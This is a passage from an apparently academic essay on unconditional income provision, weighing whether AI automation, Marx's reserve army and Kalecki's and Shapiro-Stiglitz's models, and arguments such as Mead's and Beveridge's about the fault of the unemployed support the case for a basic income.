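Scarce computing power is a better reply, at least for a while. Thompson and colleagues point out that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–13, although the specialised chips that run most AI kept improving quickly for longer. They also cite an estimate that, for many visual tasks machines can already do, people will remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. Ten years of halving would cut the cost about a thousandfold,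 so the estimate can hold only for tasks where the machine starts out far more expensive than a person, perhaps because a small firm would use it for only a few minutes a day.

Although a shortage of chips protects wages, a shortage of resources that both people and machines need can lower them. Wages rose forever in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, but when they added a fixed supply of minerals, wages peaked after about 10 years and labour stopped being scarce after 25. Restrepo acknowledges a related problem with his guarantee, since people in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy.

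The most promising reply is that customers will want some things only from a human being. Restrepo doubts this, asking whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless system as skilled as the world's best therapists were available at any hour, or deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. He may be right about medicine. Thompson and colleagues give athletes as a counterexample, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. People still watch sprinters, though cars have been faster for more than a century.

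The ceiling does not apply to work that customers will accept only from people, and such work could support a lot of people. For example, workers might receive 60 of the 100 that an economy produces each year. If AI raises output to 1,000, customers need to spend only 6% of it on such work to keep total wages at 60. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing even when full automation is possible, provided that society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

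That still leaves open who gets the 60. Sport and live music pay a few performers very well and most badly, and a displaced accountant may not be good at either. Care and hospitality could employ far more people, but those who lost other work would compete for the jobs. I would put more weight on this reply than on the other two if there were evidence on how much people will pay for a human to do the work once an equally good machine costs almost nothing.

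### The AI layoff trap

A different argument does not assume that AI can do everything. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms automate more than is good even for their own profits, because the workers each firm lays off were also other firms' customers.

The model has N identical firms in one sector. In its illustrative case, a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so a firm saves s = 0.7 on each task it automates. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, so each automated task reduces their income by 0.7. Workers spend half of their income on the sector's goods, so the sector loses ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 in sales. The firms share total sales equally, so the firm that automates loses only ℓ/N. With seven firms, it saves 0.7 per task and loses 0.05 in sales.

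Firms don't automate everything because each further task is harder to automate. In the example, the extra cost of automating the next task equals the share of tasks already automated, so a firm stops when that share reaches s − ℓ/N. With many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero and they automate 70% of tasks. If they decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at 0.7 − 0.35, or 35%. The profit and income figures below follow from the model's equations.

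| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Firms decide together | 35% | +0.061 | 75.5% |
| Many firms compete | 70% | 0 | 51% |

In this example, competition leaves the firms with the same profit as if none of them had automated anything, while workers lose almost half of their income. Firms would automate even if they foresaw this, because automating 70% is the best choice for each firm whatever its rivals do. A firm that held back would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would forgo its own savings. An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason, unless somebody could enforce it.

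A UBI does not change this incentive in the model. Employed and displaced people receive the same payment, so it adds a fixed amount to every firm's sales. Automating another task still saves a firm 0.7 and costs it almost nothing in lost sales, so firms still automate 70%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a UBI would raise living standards, and they caution against applying the result to every UBI design. In a version where new firms can enter, a UBI can widen the gap, because higher sales attract more firms and each bears a smaller part of the loss.

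A tax on profits also fails, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit maximises it in the same way as a firm that keeps all of it. Giving workers a share of profits narrows the gap, but hardly at all when there are many firms. Retraining and benefits for displaced workers reduce the lost sales, but they don't reduce automation when there are many firms.

An automation tax works because it applies to each task. A charge of 0.35 per automated task halves the firm's saving, and the firm stops automating at 35%. The government would need to know how much each firm had automated, which is hard to define, let alone measure, and firms might move the work abroad. The revenue could pay for retraining, which would lower the tax needed later.

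### What the layoff model assumes

The model's most important assumption is the share of their income that displaced workers recover, which is close to the point in dispute. At 100%, firms automate as much as is in their joint interest, and above 100%, when displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas defend a rate below 100% with evidence that displaced workers have suffered large and persistent losses. But their 30% is an illustration, and about two-thirds of the long-serving workers in the US displacement survey were back in work by January 2026, many of them at lower pay. With a recovery rate of 70%, firms would still automate 70% of tasks, although automating 55% would be in their joint interest. The model explains why firms might automate too much if displaced workers do not fully recover their income, but it does not show that they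 will not.

The main version of the model fixes wages, but in reality unemployed people might accept lower pay, making automation less attractive. An extension lets wages fall as automation spreads. This narrows the gap between how much firms automate under competition and how much would be best for them jointly, but the gap remains because each firm still bears only a fraction of the lost sales. At a wage of 0.6, for instance, the same formulas give 30% automation under competition and 9% when firms act in their joint interest. If wages fell to the cost of AI, firms would have no reason to automate, but workers would be earning 0.3.

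The assumption that owners spend nothing in the sector seems more extreme, and another extension lets them spend part of their profits there. If automation had no integration costs, the lost sales would disappear once owners spent at least ℓ/s of their profits in the sector. In the example this is half, the same share that workers spend. With integration costs, some sales are still lost, because the last tasks a firm automates save it almost nothing after those costs. Automating them adds little to owners' income, while the workers who did them lose most of theirs. With seven firms and owners who spend half their profits in the sector, automation falls only from 65% to 61%.

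Two weaknesses remain after the extensions. First, money that leaves the sector stays in the economy. Owners may spend it on other goods or invest it in data centres, and either creates work for somebody. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the problem would be worse with several sectors, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others, but they do not model this. Second, firms in the main version always produce the same quantity, so lower spending only lowers the price. Customers get the same goods for less money, a gain that the comparison of profits and wages leaves out. The authors concede a similar point about the version in which AI raises output.

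Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models a whole economy with flexible prices, in which households save and some own the machines. In the model, automation lowers total consumption when ownership is concentrated, low-skilled workers are highly exposed and retraining gets harder. It raises consumption when productivity gains are stronger and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with American data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two cases, so automation could reduce demand, but this is far from certain.

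How long a remedy must last also depends on the model. In the layoff model, the government needs the tax as long as displaced workers recover less than all of their lost income. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region where service firms, such as law offices, either keep a team of specialists who work with AI or replace much of the team. Wages are flexible, and people stop working when pay falls below what their time is worth to them. Salaries mostly stay in the region, while fees for AI go to a supplier elsewhere. Under some conditions, either of two outcomes can persist. If all firms keep their teams, local spending is high enough to pay for them, but if all firms automate, none can afford to rebuild its team alone, even though every firm would earn more if they all did.

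A temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams could then move the region to the better outcome at no cost to the public. The payments could end once the teams were back. This remedy depends on a team with AI being enough better than AI alone that customers will pay for the difference. If AI alone becomes as good as a team with AI, firms will have no commercial reason to keep the teams once the payments stop.

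## The view that capitalism needs a pool of unemployed workers

Supporters of claim 3, that capitalist economies depend on a pool of unemployed workers, often conflate the idea that unemployment is useful to employers with the idea that capitalism could not function without it. The evidence for the first idea is much better.

### Marx on surplus population

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx starts from capitalists who reinvest their profits. If they always spent the same proportion on wages, growth would sooner or later make workers scarce and raise their pay. But competition favours large, mechanised firms, so capitalists spend a growing share on machines and materials. In his example, a capital triples from £6,000 to £18,000, but the share spent on wages falls from half to a fifth, so the wage bill rises only from £3,000 to £3,600.

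Older firms shed workers whenever they replace their equipment. Marx concluded that growth itself creates a "relative surplus population", meaning more workers than capitalists can profitably employ. He contrasted this with Malthus's view that the poor have too many children.

Marx thought that these surplus workers, the reserve army of labour, restrain wages because people with jobs know that others would take their place. He thought they also supply labour in booms. When railways suddenly needed thousands of men, employers could hire them without taking them from other industries. Marx quotes Herman Merivale, an Oxford economist turned colonial official, who warned that if Britain got rid of its superfluous workers by emigration during a slump, manufacturers would be short of labour as soon as demand returned.

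When wages rise despite the reserve of unemployed workers, either investment slows or employers mechanise, and in both cases the reserve fills up again. Between 1849 and 1859, so many English farm workers left for the army, railways and mines that weekly pay in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings to eight. The farmers brought in more machinery, and according to Marx "in a moment the labourers were redundant again". This process needs no planning, since each farmer was only trying to save on wages.

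Marx divided the surplus population into three parts:

- The floating part consists of industrial workers whom employers dismiss and rehire as trade changes. It includes boys whom factories discharged when they grew up.
- The latent part consists of people in the countryside whom farming no longer needs, and who will move to the towns when jobs open up there.
- The stagnant part consists of people with very irregular work, long hours and the lowest pay, such as those who sewed at home for piece rates.

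Below them Marx placed paupers, some of whom could work and some not. Official unemployment statistics would miss much of the population he described, because a farm labourer waiting to leave for the city has a job, and so does a home worker with a few hours' sewing. The broad American measure U-6, which adds discouraged workers and those who cannot get full-time hours, comes closer to what he meant.

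Marx also predicted that the reserve army would grow as society became richer, although he allowed that other circumstances would modify this "law". The prediction has not held up well in rich countries. American unemployment showed no long-run rise over the twentieth century, while real wages grew severalfold. However, his account of how unemployment holds down wages does not depend on this prediction.

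### Kalecki on why employers might oppose full employment

In his 1943 essay "Political Aspects of Full Employment", the Polish economist Michał Kalecki asked why business leaders would object to governments borrowing and spending to end a slump. Governments had learned that this worked. It would also raise profits, because higher spending means higher sales, and firms could pass much of any wage increase on in prices.

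Kalecki gave three reasons why business leaders oppose full employment maintained by government spending. First, while employment depends on private investment, a government has to avoid upsetting business confidence, but it no longer has to once it can create jobs itself. Second, business leaders dislike what the government might spend the money on, such as public enterprises that compete with them or subsidies that let people live without earning. The third reason, which matters most here, is that under lasting full employment workers would no longer fear dismissal, so they would strike more and obey less. Kalecki thought employers valued factory discipline and political stability more than the extra profit full employment would bring.

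Kalecki therefore expected a political business cycle, in which governments would spend in a slump, when nearly everyone wanted them to, and business would press them to cut back as full employment approached. Sawyer (2023), reassessing the argument eighty years on in *Political Aspects of Full Employment*, explains that Kalecki considered full employment feasible under capitalism as far as demand was concerned, and thought the obstacles were political. Toporowski (2023), in *Political Aspects of Full Employment in Retrospect*, goes further and argues that Kalecki saw full employment as a transition to socialism.

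Kalecki's argument has a gap that Marx's does not. A farmer who buys a threshing machine serves his own interest, but a manufacturer who lobbies against full employment gives up sales to benefit employers as a class. Kalecki's argument therefore holds only if employers are well organised or governments anticipate what employers want.

### Unemployment as a penalty for shirking

A mainstream model reaches a similar conclusion without reference to class. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) assume that effort is unpleasant and that employers cannot watch everyone all the time. If there were no unemployment and every firm paid the same, a worker sacked for idling could immediately get an identical job, so everyone would idle. One firm can solve this problem by paying above the going rate. When all firms do so, none pays more than the others,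 but the higher wages lead them to hire fewer people. Losing a job then means a period of unemployment, which is enough to keep people working.

The lowest wage at which workers will not shirk is

w = benefit + e + (e/q)(b/u + r)

- w is the required wage.
- The benefit is what an unemployed person receives.
- e is the cost of effort to the worker, measured in money.
- q is the rate at which employers catch and dismiss a worker who shirks.
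- b is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, such as a move to another town.
- u is the unemployment rate, written as a fraction.
- r is the rate at which workers discount the future.

Suppose the benefit is 10 and e is 2, both in thousands of dollars a year, with q = 0.5, b = 0.1 and r = 0.05, also per year. A shirker saves 2 a year in effort and faces dismissal at a rate of 0.5 a year, so dismissal must cost him at least 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 to deter him. Its cost depends on how long he would then be out of work. At 10% unemployment, the average spell lasts about 13 months, and a wage of 16.2 is enough to prevent shirking. At 5%, the average spell is about six months, and employers have to pay 20.2. At 1%, they would have to pay 52.2, and as unemployment approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit.

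The unemployed in this model would work for less than the going wage, but employers turn them down because workers on lower pay would have no reason to exert themselves. The unemployment is therefore involuntary, which supports claim 2, that people without work are not at fault. It is also inefficient. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that the government could raise employment and output by taxing profits to subsidise wages, though the owners would lose if they and the workers are different people.

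Direct evidence for the mechanism is thin. In his lecture slides *Efficiency Wages*, Acemoglu (2024) describes a study by Cappelli and Chauvin of a car manufacturer that paid the same wage at plants across the country. The plants had fewer disciplinary dismissals where other local employers paid less and workers therefore had more to lose by being fired. Acemoglu asks whether this is sufficient evidence. It probably isn't, because a plant that pays well by local standards can also choose more conscientious applicants.

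Shapiro and Stiglitz did not think this was the main source of unemployment. They expected it to matter most in lower-paid manual work, where employers pay less attention to a person's employment history. A worker who would lose a good reputation, a pension or years of firm-specific skill if fired has reason to work hard even at full employment.

### What the model implies for unconditional provision

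Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that benefits for the unemployed raise the required wage because they reduce the penalty of dismissal. If the benefit in the example rises from 10 to 12, the required wage at 10% unemployment rises from 16.2 to 18.2. If employers could pay no more than 16.2, they would cut jobs until unemployment reached 20%. This is an extreme case, since in practice some of the adjustment would come through higher pay.

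Shapiro and Stiglitz did not discuss a UBI, but we can apply their formula to one. The results below are our inference from their model. These results assume that unemployment stays at 10% and leave out the taxes that would pay for the UBI.

| Policy | Wage that employers must pay |
|---|---|
| Benefit of 10, no UBI | 16.2 |
| Benefit of 12, no UBI | 18.2 |
| Benefit of 10 plus a UBI of 10, if people value each extra dollar equally | 16.2 |
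| Benefit of 10 plus a UBI of 10, if people value equal percentage changes equally | 22.4 |
| UBI of 10 in place of the benefit | 6.2 |

In the third row, a worker receives the UBI whether or not she keeps her job, so she loses exactly as much from dismissal as before.

This changes if an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more. Without a UBI, dismissal cuts a worker's income from 16.2 to 10, a fall of 38%. With one, her income drops from 26.2 to 20, a fall of 24%, so she has less to fear from dismissal. Employers would have to raise the wage from 16.2 to 22.4 to make the fall 38% again. So in this model a UBI strengthens workers only to the extent that it makes them less afraid of losing their jobs. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who advocates basic income, relies on this effect. In *Universal Basic Income* (2024) he writes that an economy with a UBI "does not use fear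 as a motivator", provided that the payment covers basic needs.

In the last row, a UBI of 10 replaces the unemployment benefit, so people without work are no better off, while employed people receive 10 on top of their pay. This should worry supporters on the left, because employers could then pay as little as 6.2 and still get full effort. A minimum wage might prevent this, and so might workers who would rather live on the UBI than take a job at that pay. Bowles (1992), in *Is income security possible in a capitalist economy?*, modelled how this type of reform, which replaces means-tested and employment-related programmes with an unconditional grant to all adults, would affect effort, wages and profitability.

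Taxes also complicate the third row. If a 20% tax on wages paid for the UBI, employers would have to offer 20.25 for workers to keep 16.2. A tax on land or inheritances would not have that effect.

### The NAIRU

Many economists who reject Marx also believe that unemployment cannot safely fall below a certain level. They call this level, at which inflation stays steady, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment, or NAIRU. When unemployment is lower, employers compete for scarce workers, so wages rise faster than productivity. Firms raise prices to cover their costs, workers ask for more to keep up with prices, and inflation climbs from year to year. Suppose the NAIRU is 5% and each percentage point below it adds half a point to inflation every year. If a government held unemployment at 4%, inflation would rise from 2% to 2.5%, then 3%, and so on until the government abandoned the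 policy.

Both Marx and economists who accept the NAIRU argue that unemployment weakens workers' demands for higher pay. Marx thought this kept wages from cutting into profits, and that unemployment would end with private ownership of the means of production. Economists who accept the NAIRU think it restrains inflation, and that better training, job centres or wage bargaining could reduce how much unemployment a country needs. The NAIRU also includes people who are between jobs. The shirking model offers one possible reason why a NAIRU exists, since it too has an unemployment rate below which employers cannot hold wages down.

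The NAIRU is a weak guide to policy because nobody can observe it. In 2012 most Federal Reserve officials put the normal long-run rate of American unemployment between 5% and 6%. By late 2019 the actual rate was 3.5%, with inflation close to 2%.

The NAIRU matters to the moral case for provision. When a central bank raises interest rates because it considers unemployment too low, it expects some people to lose their jobs or take longer to find one. It does this for the public's benefit, and those people did nothing to deserve it. This is a more direct argument for supporting them than anything in Marx, although it justifies support for the unemployed and not necessarily for everyone.

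### Do wages rise when workers are scarce?

All these accounts imply that pay should be higher where unemployment is lower, and it is. In *An Introduction to the Wage Curve*, Blanchflower and Oswald (1995) compared people's pay with the unemployment rate in their area, allowing for age, schooling, gender, race and other factors. The elasticity was about −0.1, so pay in a place with 10% unemployment is about 7% lower than in an otherwise similar place with 5%. By the time they wrote *The Wage Curve* (2006), researchers had found this pattern in 40 countries.

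The effect is real but modest. In the worked example above, the same difference in unemployment lowered the required wage by 20%, so the example, whose numbers are invented, overstates how strongly unemployment disciplines workers. An earlier paper, *The Wage Curve* (Blanchflower and Oswald, 1990), also found that the curve flattens at high unemployment. If so, unemployment of 15% restrains wages hardly more than unemployment of 10%. *The Wage Curve Reloaded* (2005) reports higher wages in US states with more generous support for the unemployed, as the shirking model predicts, though rich states may simply be able to afford both.

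A test came after the pandemic, when American employers struggled to fill vacancies. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that real hourly pay at the 10th percentile (the level below which the lowest-paid tenth of workers fall) rose by 7.8% between January 2020 and June 2023. Pay at the top fell behind, reversing about a third of the previous four decades' growth in the gap between high and low wages. The gap narrowed more in states with tighter labour markets, and it narrowed even in states that had kept to the federal minimum wage, so higher state minimums were not the main cause.

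The gains came from people changing jobs. Workers under 40 without a college education did especially well because they left low-paying employers for better-paying ones. Employers raised pay because their workers could find better jobs elsewhere, whether or not anyone was tempted to shirk, so the mechanism differs from the one in Shapiro and Stiglitz. It fits Marx's more general point that employers have the advantage when workers are plentiful.

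Aboobaker and Skott (2025), in *The Recent Compression of US Wage Inequality*, doubt that a tight labour market explains most of the narrowing gap between high and low wages. The gap was already narrowing in the first half of 2021, when the labour market was slacker than in 2019 by the usual measures. They give more weight to the sudden reopening of restaurants and hotels, and to government payments and forced savings that let low-paid workers hold out for better offers. Autor and colleagues agree that such payments may have raised the lowest wage workers would accept, but they did not test this.

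If Aboobaker and Skott are right, the episode suggests that cash can strengthen workers' bargaining position. But it is poor evidence about a UBI, because the United States sent cheques to most households, employed or not, while also paying large supplements to people who had lost their jobs. In the shirking model, only the supplements are certain to raise wages.

In *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, Dube found that low wages had kept most of their relative gains up to November 2025, although they barely grew in real terms that year. He expects low wages to weaken first if unemployment rises.

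The same period also fits Kalecki's claim that employers can profit from a boom. Aboobaker and Skott report that the profit share rose, and that the top 1%'s share of national income grew from 18.2% in 2020 to 20.7% in 2023, while the bottom half's fell from 13.7% to 13.4%. Low-paid workers narrowed the gap with better-paid workers, but not with the owners of capital.

### Does capitalism need them?

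The wage evidence supports the claim that unemployment restrains pay, but it does not show that anyone creates unemployment for that purpose. Marx's account does not depend on such intent, because the reserve army comes from each firm's own decision to mechanise, and its usefulness to employers is a by-product. Kalecki does attribute motives to employers, so his argument needs evidence that a wage curve cannot provide, about what business leaders wanted and whether governments gave it to them.

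It also doesn't show that capitalism would break down without the unemployed. The shirking model comes closest to proving that unemployment is necessary, but the amount it requires depends on q, which measures how quickly employers catch shirkers. If employers in the example caught shirkers twice as fast, a wage of 16.2 would keep everyone working at 4.9% unemployment instead of 10%, though workers might dislike the surveillance. In professions where people care about their reputation or their work, employers may not need a reserve of unemployed workers at all.

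Unemployment also varies widely between capitalist countries. In 2013 it was about 26% in Spain and 4% in Japan, and in Switzerland in the 1960s it was almost zero. A Marxist can fairly reply that Swiss employers had a reserve army abroad, since they recruited heavily in Italy and many of those workers left Switzerland when jobs disappeared in the mid-1970s. Marx would have recognised the Italian villages as a latent surplus population. He also admitted that colonies could lack a reserve army, and said that capitalists there turned to force and the state to obtain labour.

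But such replies weaken the claim. If the reserve can consist of foreigners, farmers, housewives or part-time workers, then almost any country has one, and the claim no longer implies that a given number of its citizens must be out of work. The comparison does show that policy and institutions can make the difference between 4% and 26%. Someone who uses claim 3 as a premise for unconditional provision can reasonably say that capitalist economies usually have some involuntary unemployment, but it is much harder to defend saying that they must have a lot of it.

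Claim 3 is also hard to reconcile with the strong form of claim 1. Employers want a reserve of workers because they expect to need workers. If machines could do everything, employers would no longer need the unemployed as a threat to people with jobs or as recruits for the next boom. A supporter of both claims therefore has to apply them to different periods. The later period, when machines can do everything, is more worrying for people without property because they would have lost even the power to strike.

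### Benanav on weak growth

Aaron Benanav accepts that there are too few good jobs but rejects automation as the explanation. He points out that employment in an industry grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus productivity growth. If factories raise output by 6% a year and output per worker by 5%, they add about 1% more jobs a year. If output growth then falls to 1% and productivity growth to 2%, they lose about 1% of their jobs a year, even though technology is advancing more slowly than before.

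According to Benanav, this is what happened to manufacturing in rich countries from the 1970s. As more countries built factories to serve the same world markets, capacity exceeded demand, prices came under pressure and firms invested less. Services did not replace manufacturing as a source of growth, because it is hard to raise productivity in work such as cleaning or care. Productivity growth slowed as jobs disappeared, whereas it should have sped up if automation had been the cause.

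Benanav also explains why the result is seldom mass unemployment. Most people cannot afford to stay out of work for long, so they accept part-time, temporary or informal jobs at low pay. He therefore calls the problem underemployment. This is close to Marx's stagnant surplus population, but Marx expected rapid accumulation to make workers redundant, whereas Benanav blames accumulation that is too slow to absorb them.

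His explanation covers the decades before generative AI and could stop being true. If AI began to displace people on a large scale, output per worker should rise quickly while employment stagnated, a pattern he did not find in the earlier figures. Until that happens, a shortage of good jobs is not in itself evidence of automation. His argument also changes what a UBI would have to achieve. Many of the people he has in mind already work but have low and uncertain pay, so a payment that stopped when they found a job would do little for them.

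## The view that unemployment is the individual's fault

Many people reject claim 2, that people left jobless by automation are not at fault. They believe that anyone who looked hard enough, learned a useful skill or accepted the jobs on offer would be working. Hardly anyone disputes that effort, skills and choices affect who finds work. The stronger view is that they also explain why unemployment exists at all. If that were true, automation would leave nobody jobless for long except by choice, and the argument from blamelessness would fail.

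### Lawrence Mead's case

The political scientist Lawrence Mead has defended a version of this view since the 1980s without calling the poor lazy. In *Making Welfare Work* (2013), his testimony to a US congressional committee, Mead argued that most welfare recipients want to work but many need a requirement before they get a job. He recommends "help and hassle", which means childcare and wage subsidies along with officials who check that people are working.

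Mead's main evidence is that poor people seldom blame a lack of jobs. In 2007 only 5% of poor American adults without work said they were not working because they could not find a job. In 2011, after a severe recession, the figure was still only 12%, and illness, retirement and family obligations remained more common reasons. In 2008–09 Mead also asked child-support and criminal-justice officials in six states whether low-skilled men could find work. Nearly all said yes, though they added that jobs were scarcer than in better times.

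These figures mostly describe people outside the labour force, so the 5% is weak evidence about job seekers' chances of finding work. That figure also more than doubled in four years, which the recession can explain but a change in the character of the poor can't.

Mead's political argument is stronger. He thinks voters will pay for generous support only if they believe recipients are doing their part. In 1996 Congress tied cash aid for poor families to work, and the number of recipients fell sharply. Congress then extended health insurance to more children, added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, and passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Mead cannot imagine Congress taking these steps if 14 million Americans had still been on cash welfare. The order of events fits his theory, but elections and rising medical costs could also explain why Congress expanded these programs. If he is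 right, a payment without a work requirement could weaken support for the rest of the welfare state.

### Work requirements and sanctions

Search requirements could reduce unemployment by shortening the time people take to find work. In the invented town where ten people lose their jobs every month and take two months to find another, about 20 are unemployed at any time. If requiring them to apply for jobs every week cut that time to six weeks, the number would fall to about 15. But employers would need to have vacancies that were unfilled for lack of applicants, or to create jobs because recruiting had become easier.

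Mead takes the 1996 welfare reform as his model. It required states to put half of their welfare cases into "work activities" by 2002. The share of welfare mothers in such activities doubled to about a third, the rolls fell by more than two-thirds, and most of those who left found jobs. Mead gives part of the credit to wage subsidies, childcare and "superb economic conditions", so the fall does not measure the effect of the requirements alone.

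The number of claimants can also fall without a rise in employment. By Mead's account, many mothers escaped the work tests by moving to a disability benefit, although officials had not previously classed them as disabled. The reform did not ensure that mothers could support themselves without welfare or would move up to better-paid jobs. But Mead reports that poverty fell and that fears for the children proved groundless.

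Sanctions are benefit cuts for people who break the rules. American states are allowed to cut just the adult's part of the grant and keep paying for the children. Mead complains that this let thousands of mothers in California and New York ignore the work test, and he wants officials to close such cases entirely. That would make the threat more serious, but the children would lose the money too. His evidence that children came to no harm only weakly supports this proposal, because it comes from a period when two of the largest states kept paying for them.

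Mead would also extend work tests to disability benefits. He praised Britain for reassessing disability claimants, finding many employable and making their benefits depend on efforts to work. But a claimant judged healthy enough to work still needs an employer to hire her.

### From the Poor Laws to Beveridge

The idea that relief must not reward idleness shaped English law long before there were unemployment statistics. Under a system that dated from 1601, parishes supported the poor, including people fit to work. In 1834 a Royal Commission recommended a complete overhaul. Its report, which The Peel Web's *Principles of a sound system of Poor Relief* reproduces in part, separated indigence from poverty. The indigent could not work, or could not earn a living from their work. The poor could earn a living, but had to work for a bare subsistence. The Commission held that only the indigent should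 receive relief.

The commissioners' first condition for relief was that a pauper's situation must be worse than that of the lowest-paid independent labourer. This became known as "less eligibility", where "eligible" meant desirable. They argued that labourers would otherwise give up their jobs to become paupers, and that every penny that made paupers better off than labourers was "a bounty on indolence and vice". They complained that workhouse inmates almost always ate better than families in cottages, and that prisoners generally ate better still.

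The workhouse was supposed to apply this principle without anyone having to investigate a claimant's character. If the parish offered help only inside a grim institution, people who could manage without it would stay away. Reformers thought this would separate the deserving from the undeserving, since anyone who accepted such terms must lack the moral determination to survive outside. But the test measured desperation, so it could not distinguish a bricklayer whose trade had collapsed from one who drank if both were hungry enough to enter.

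The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson traces such attitudes to a split in the Protestant work ethic. *Hijacked* (2023) starts with seventeenth-century Puritans who condemned idle beggars and the idle rich alike and thought workers were entitled to living wages and healthy conditions, as she explains in Anderson and Klein's interview *The Progressive Work Ethic for Labour* (2026). What she calls the conservative work ethic kept the discipline for the poor but largely released the rich from their duties. Thomas Malthus, its most prominent spokesman against the Poor Laws, claimed that relief led workers to quit their jobs, drink and abandon their families. Publishers Weekly's review of *Hijacked* adds Jeremy Bentham to this group and describes John Locke's late belief that the unemployed needed harsh punishment.

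Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill belong to the other strand, the progressive work ethic. Its supporters also valued work, and concluded that workers should have high wages, free education, unions and social insurance. So a person can believe in the work ethic without blaming the unemployed. Anderson thinks left-wing parties absorbed some of the conservative version, and her examples are the American reform that Mead admires and Germany's Hartz reforms of the early 2000s. She thinks the Hartz reforms reduced unemployment by making work more precarious.

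Anderson's history doesn't refute Mead, because a belief can have ugly origins and still be true. Mead also combines his requirements with help that Malthus would have opposed. William Beveridge, who later designed much of the British welfare state, more directly challenged the view that unemployment is the individual's fault. He published *Unemployment: A Problem of Industry* in 1909, after investigating the unemployed in London's East End.

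Beveridge left individual character out of his main analysis for three reasons, which Komine sets out in *Beveridge on Unemployment in 1909* (2001). He thought that few people were "unemployable", that improving workmen's characters would not remove the economic causes of unemployment, and that the word "unemployable" had no fixed meaning, because the best carpenter might be unemployable as a typesetter. He conceded that better character would reduce idleness somewhat, but thought it more practical to change the industrial conditions that made people idle or careless.

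Beveridge's best example was the docks. Ships arrived irregularly, so employers hired by the day, and each dock relied on its own crowd of men waiting at the gate. If ten docks each need between 50 and 100 men a day, with an average of 75, and each keeps 100 waiting, then 1,000 men share an average of 750 jobs a day. If one office sent men to whichever docks needed them, far fewer would have to wait, because high demand at some docks would partly offset low demand at others. The shortage of work in this example does not depend on the men's character. Beveridge thought that nearly every trade needed a reserve of labour for similar reasons, which brings him close to Marx, but he expected better organisation to shrink it.

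He therefore proposed labour exchanges to shorten the gaps between jobs and insurance to support people during them. Parliament soon created both, and The Spectator's *Twenty Years After* (1930) credits his policy. Beveridge still kept the test of willingness to work. An exchange could offer a claimant a job and see whether he took it, which would be a fairer test than the workhouse because he could fail it only by refusing an actual job.

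Later researchers also began to ask whether blaming the unemployed reversed cause and effect. Before 1914, as Welshman describes in *The concept of the unemployable* (2006), "unemployable" covered both people who could not work and people who would not. Between the wars, social researchers paid more attention in their surveys to how long-term unemployment makes people unemployable.

### 100 job seekers and 90 jobs

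Suppose that 100 people want work and there are 90 jobs. Employers choose the applicants they like best, and ten people are left without work. A researcher who compares these ten with the other 90 may find that they have less schooling, send fewer applications and are more often late. These differences help explain which people are unemployed, but not why there are ten of them. If one of the ten takes a course and gets one of the 90 jobs, somebody else goes without. If all 100 send twice as many applications, ten will still be unemployed because the number of jobs has not changed.

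The same reasoning applies if machines take over ten of 100 jobs. The people left without work may well be the least skilled, but their skills are no worse than they were a year earlier, when they all had jobs.

Mead objects to such comparisons because jobs keep changing hands, so the ratio of job seekers to openings reveals little. The rate of turnover does matter a good deal to the individual. If nine of the 90 jobs become vacant every month and new people fill them, the average spell without work is 10 ÷ 9 months, or about five weeks. If only one job becomes vacant each month, it is ten months. Someone who persists will find work soon in the first case, but in both cases ten people are unemployed on any given day.

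A man who never applies for a job is still arguably responsible for being one of the ten without work, even though somebody else would have taken his place had he tried. But he isn't responsible for the shortage of jobs, and cutting his benefit will not end it.

The argument depends on the number of jobs staying at 90 whatever the job seekers do. Treating that number as permanently fixed is the lump of labour fallacy, because better skills can raise it. Suppose employers have filled the 90 jobs and would also hire ten electricians if they could find any. Training the ten unemployed people as electricians would then end unemployment, and refusing the training might be a fault. If employers wanted only three electricians, seven people would still be out of work even if all ten trained. Beveridge recognised that unfilled vacancies and unemployed workers often exist at the same time.

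Lower wage demands can also create jobs. A café that would not hire another waiter at $15 an hour might do so at $12. A minimum wage can prevent this, as can employers' fear that lower-paid workers will shirk. If pay falls across a whole town, its cafés may also lose customers. Automation makes the moral question harder. A clerk whom a machine could replace for $3 an hour might keep her job by accepting $3. If she refused, few people would say her unemployment was her fault, even though it would literally be a choice.

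Whether job seekers can change the number of jobs, and by how much, is a factual question, and the answer will vary by place and year. Large differences in unemployment, such as the one between Spain and Japan in 2013, are hard to explain by character alone.

### How employers judge people without work

Being unemployed can itself make a person harder to employ. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) tested this in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* by sending about 12,000 fictitious résumés to some 3,000 postings for sales, customer service, administrative and clerical jobs in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. They randomly assigned whether each applicant had a job and, if not, how long the applicant had been out of work, from one to 36 months. Any difference in employers' responses therefore could not come from the applicants' real abilities.

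About 7% of applicants who had been out of work for one month got a callback for an interview. At eight months the rate was about 4%, a fall of about 45%, and after that it hardly changed. By comparison, an earlier experiment found that applicants with black-sounding names received about 33% fewer callbacks than those with white-sounding names.

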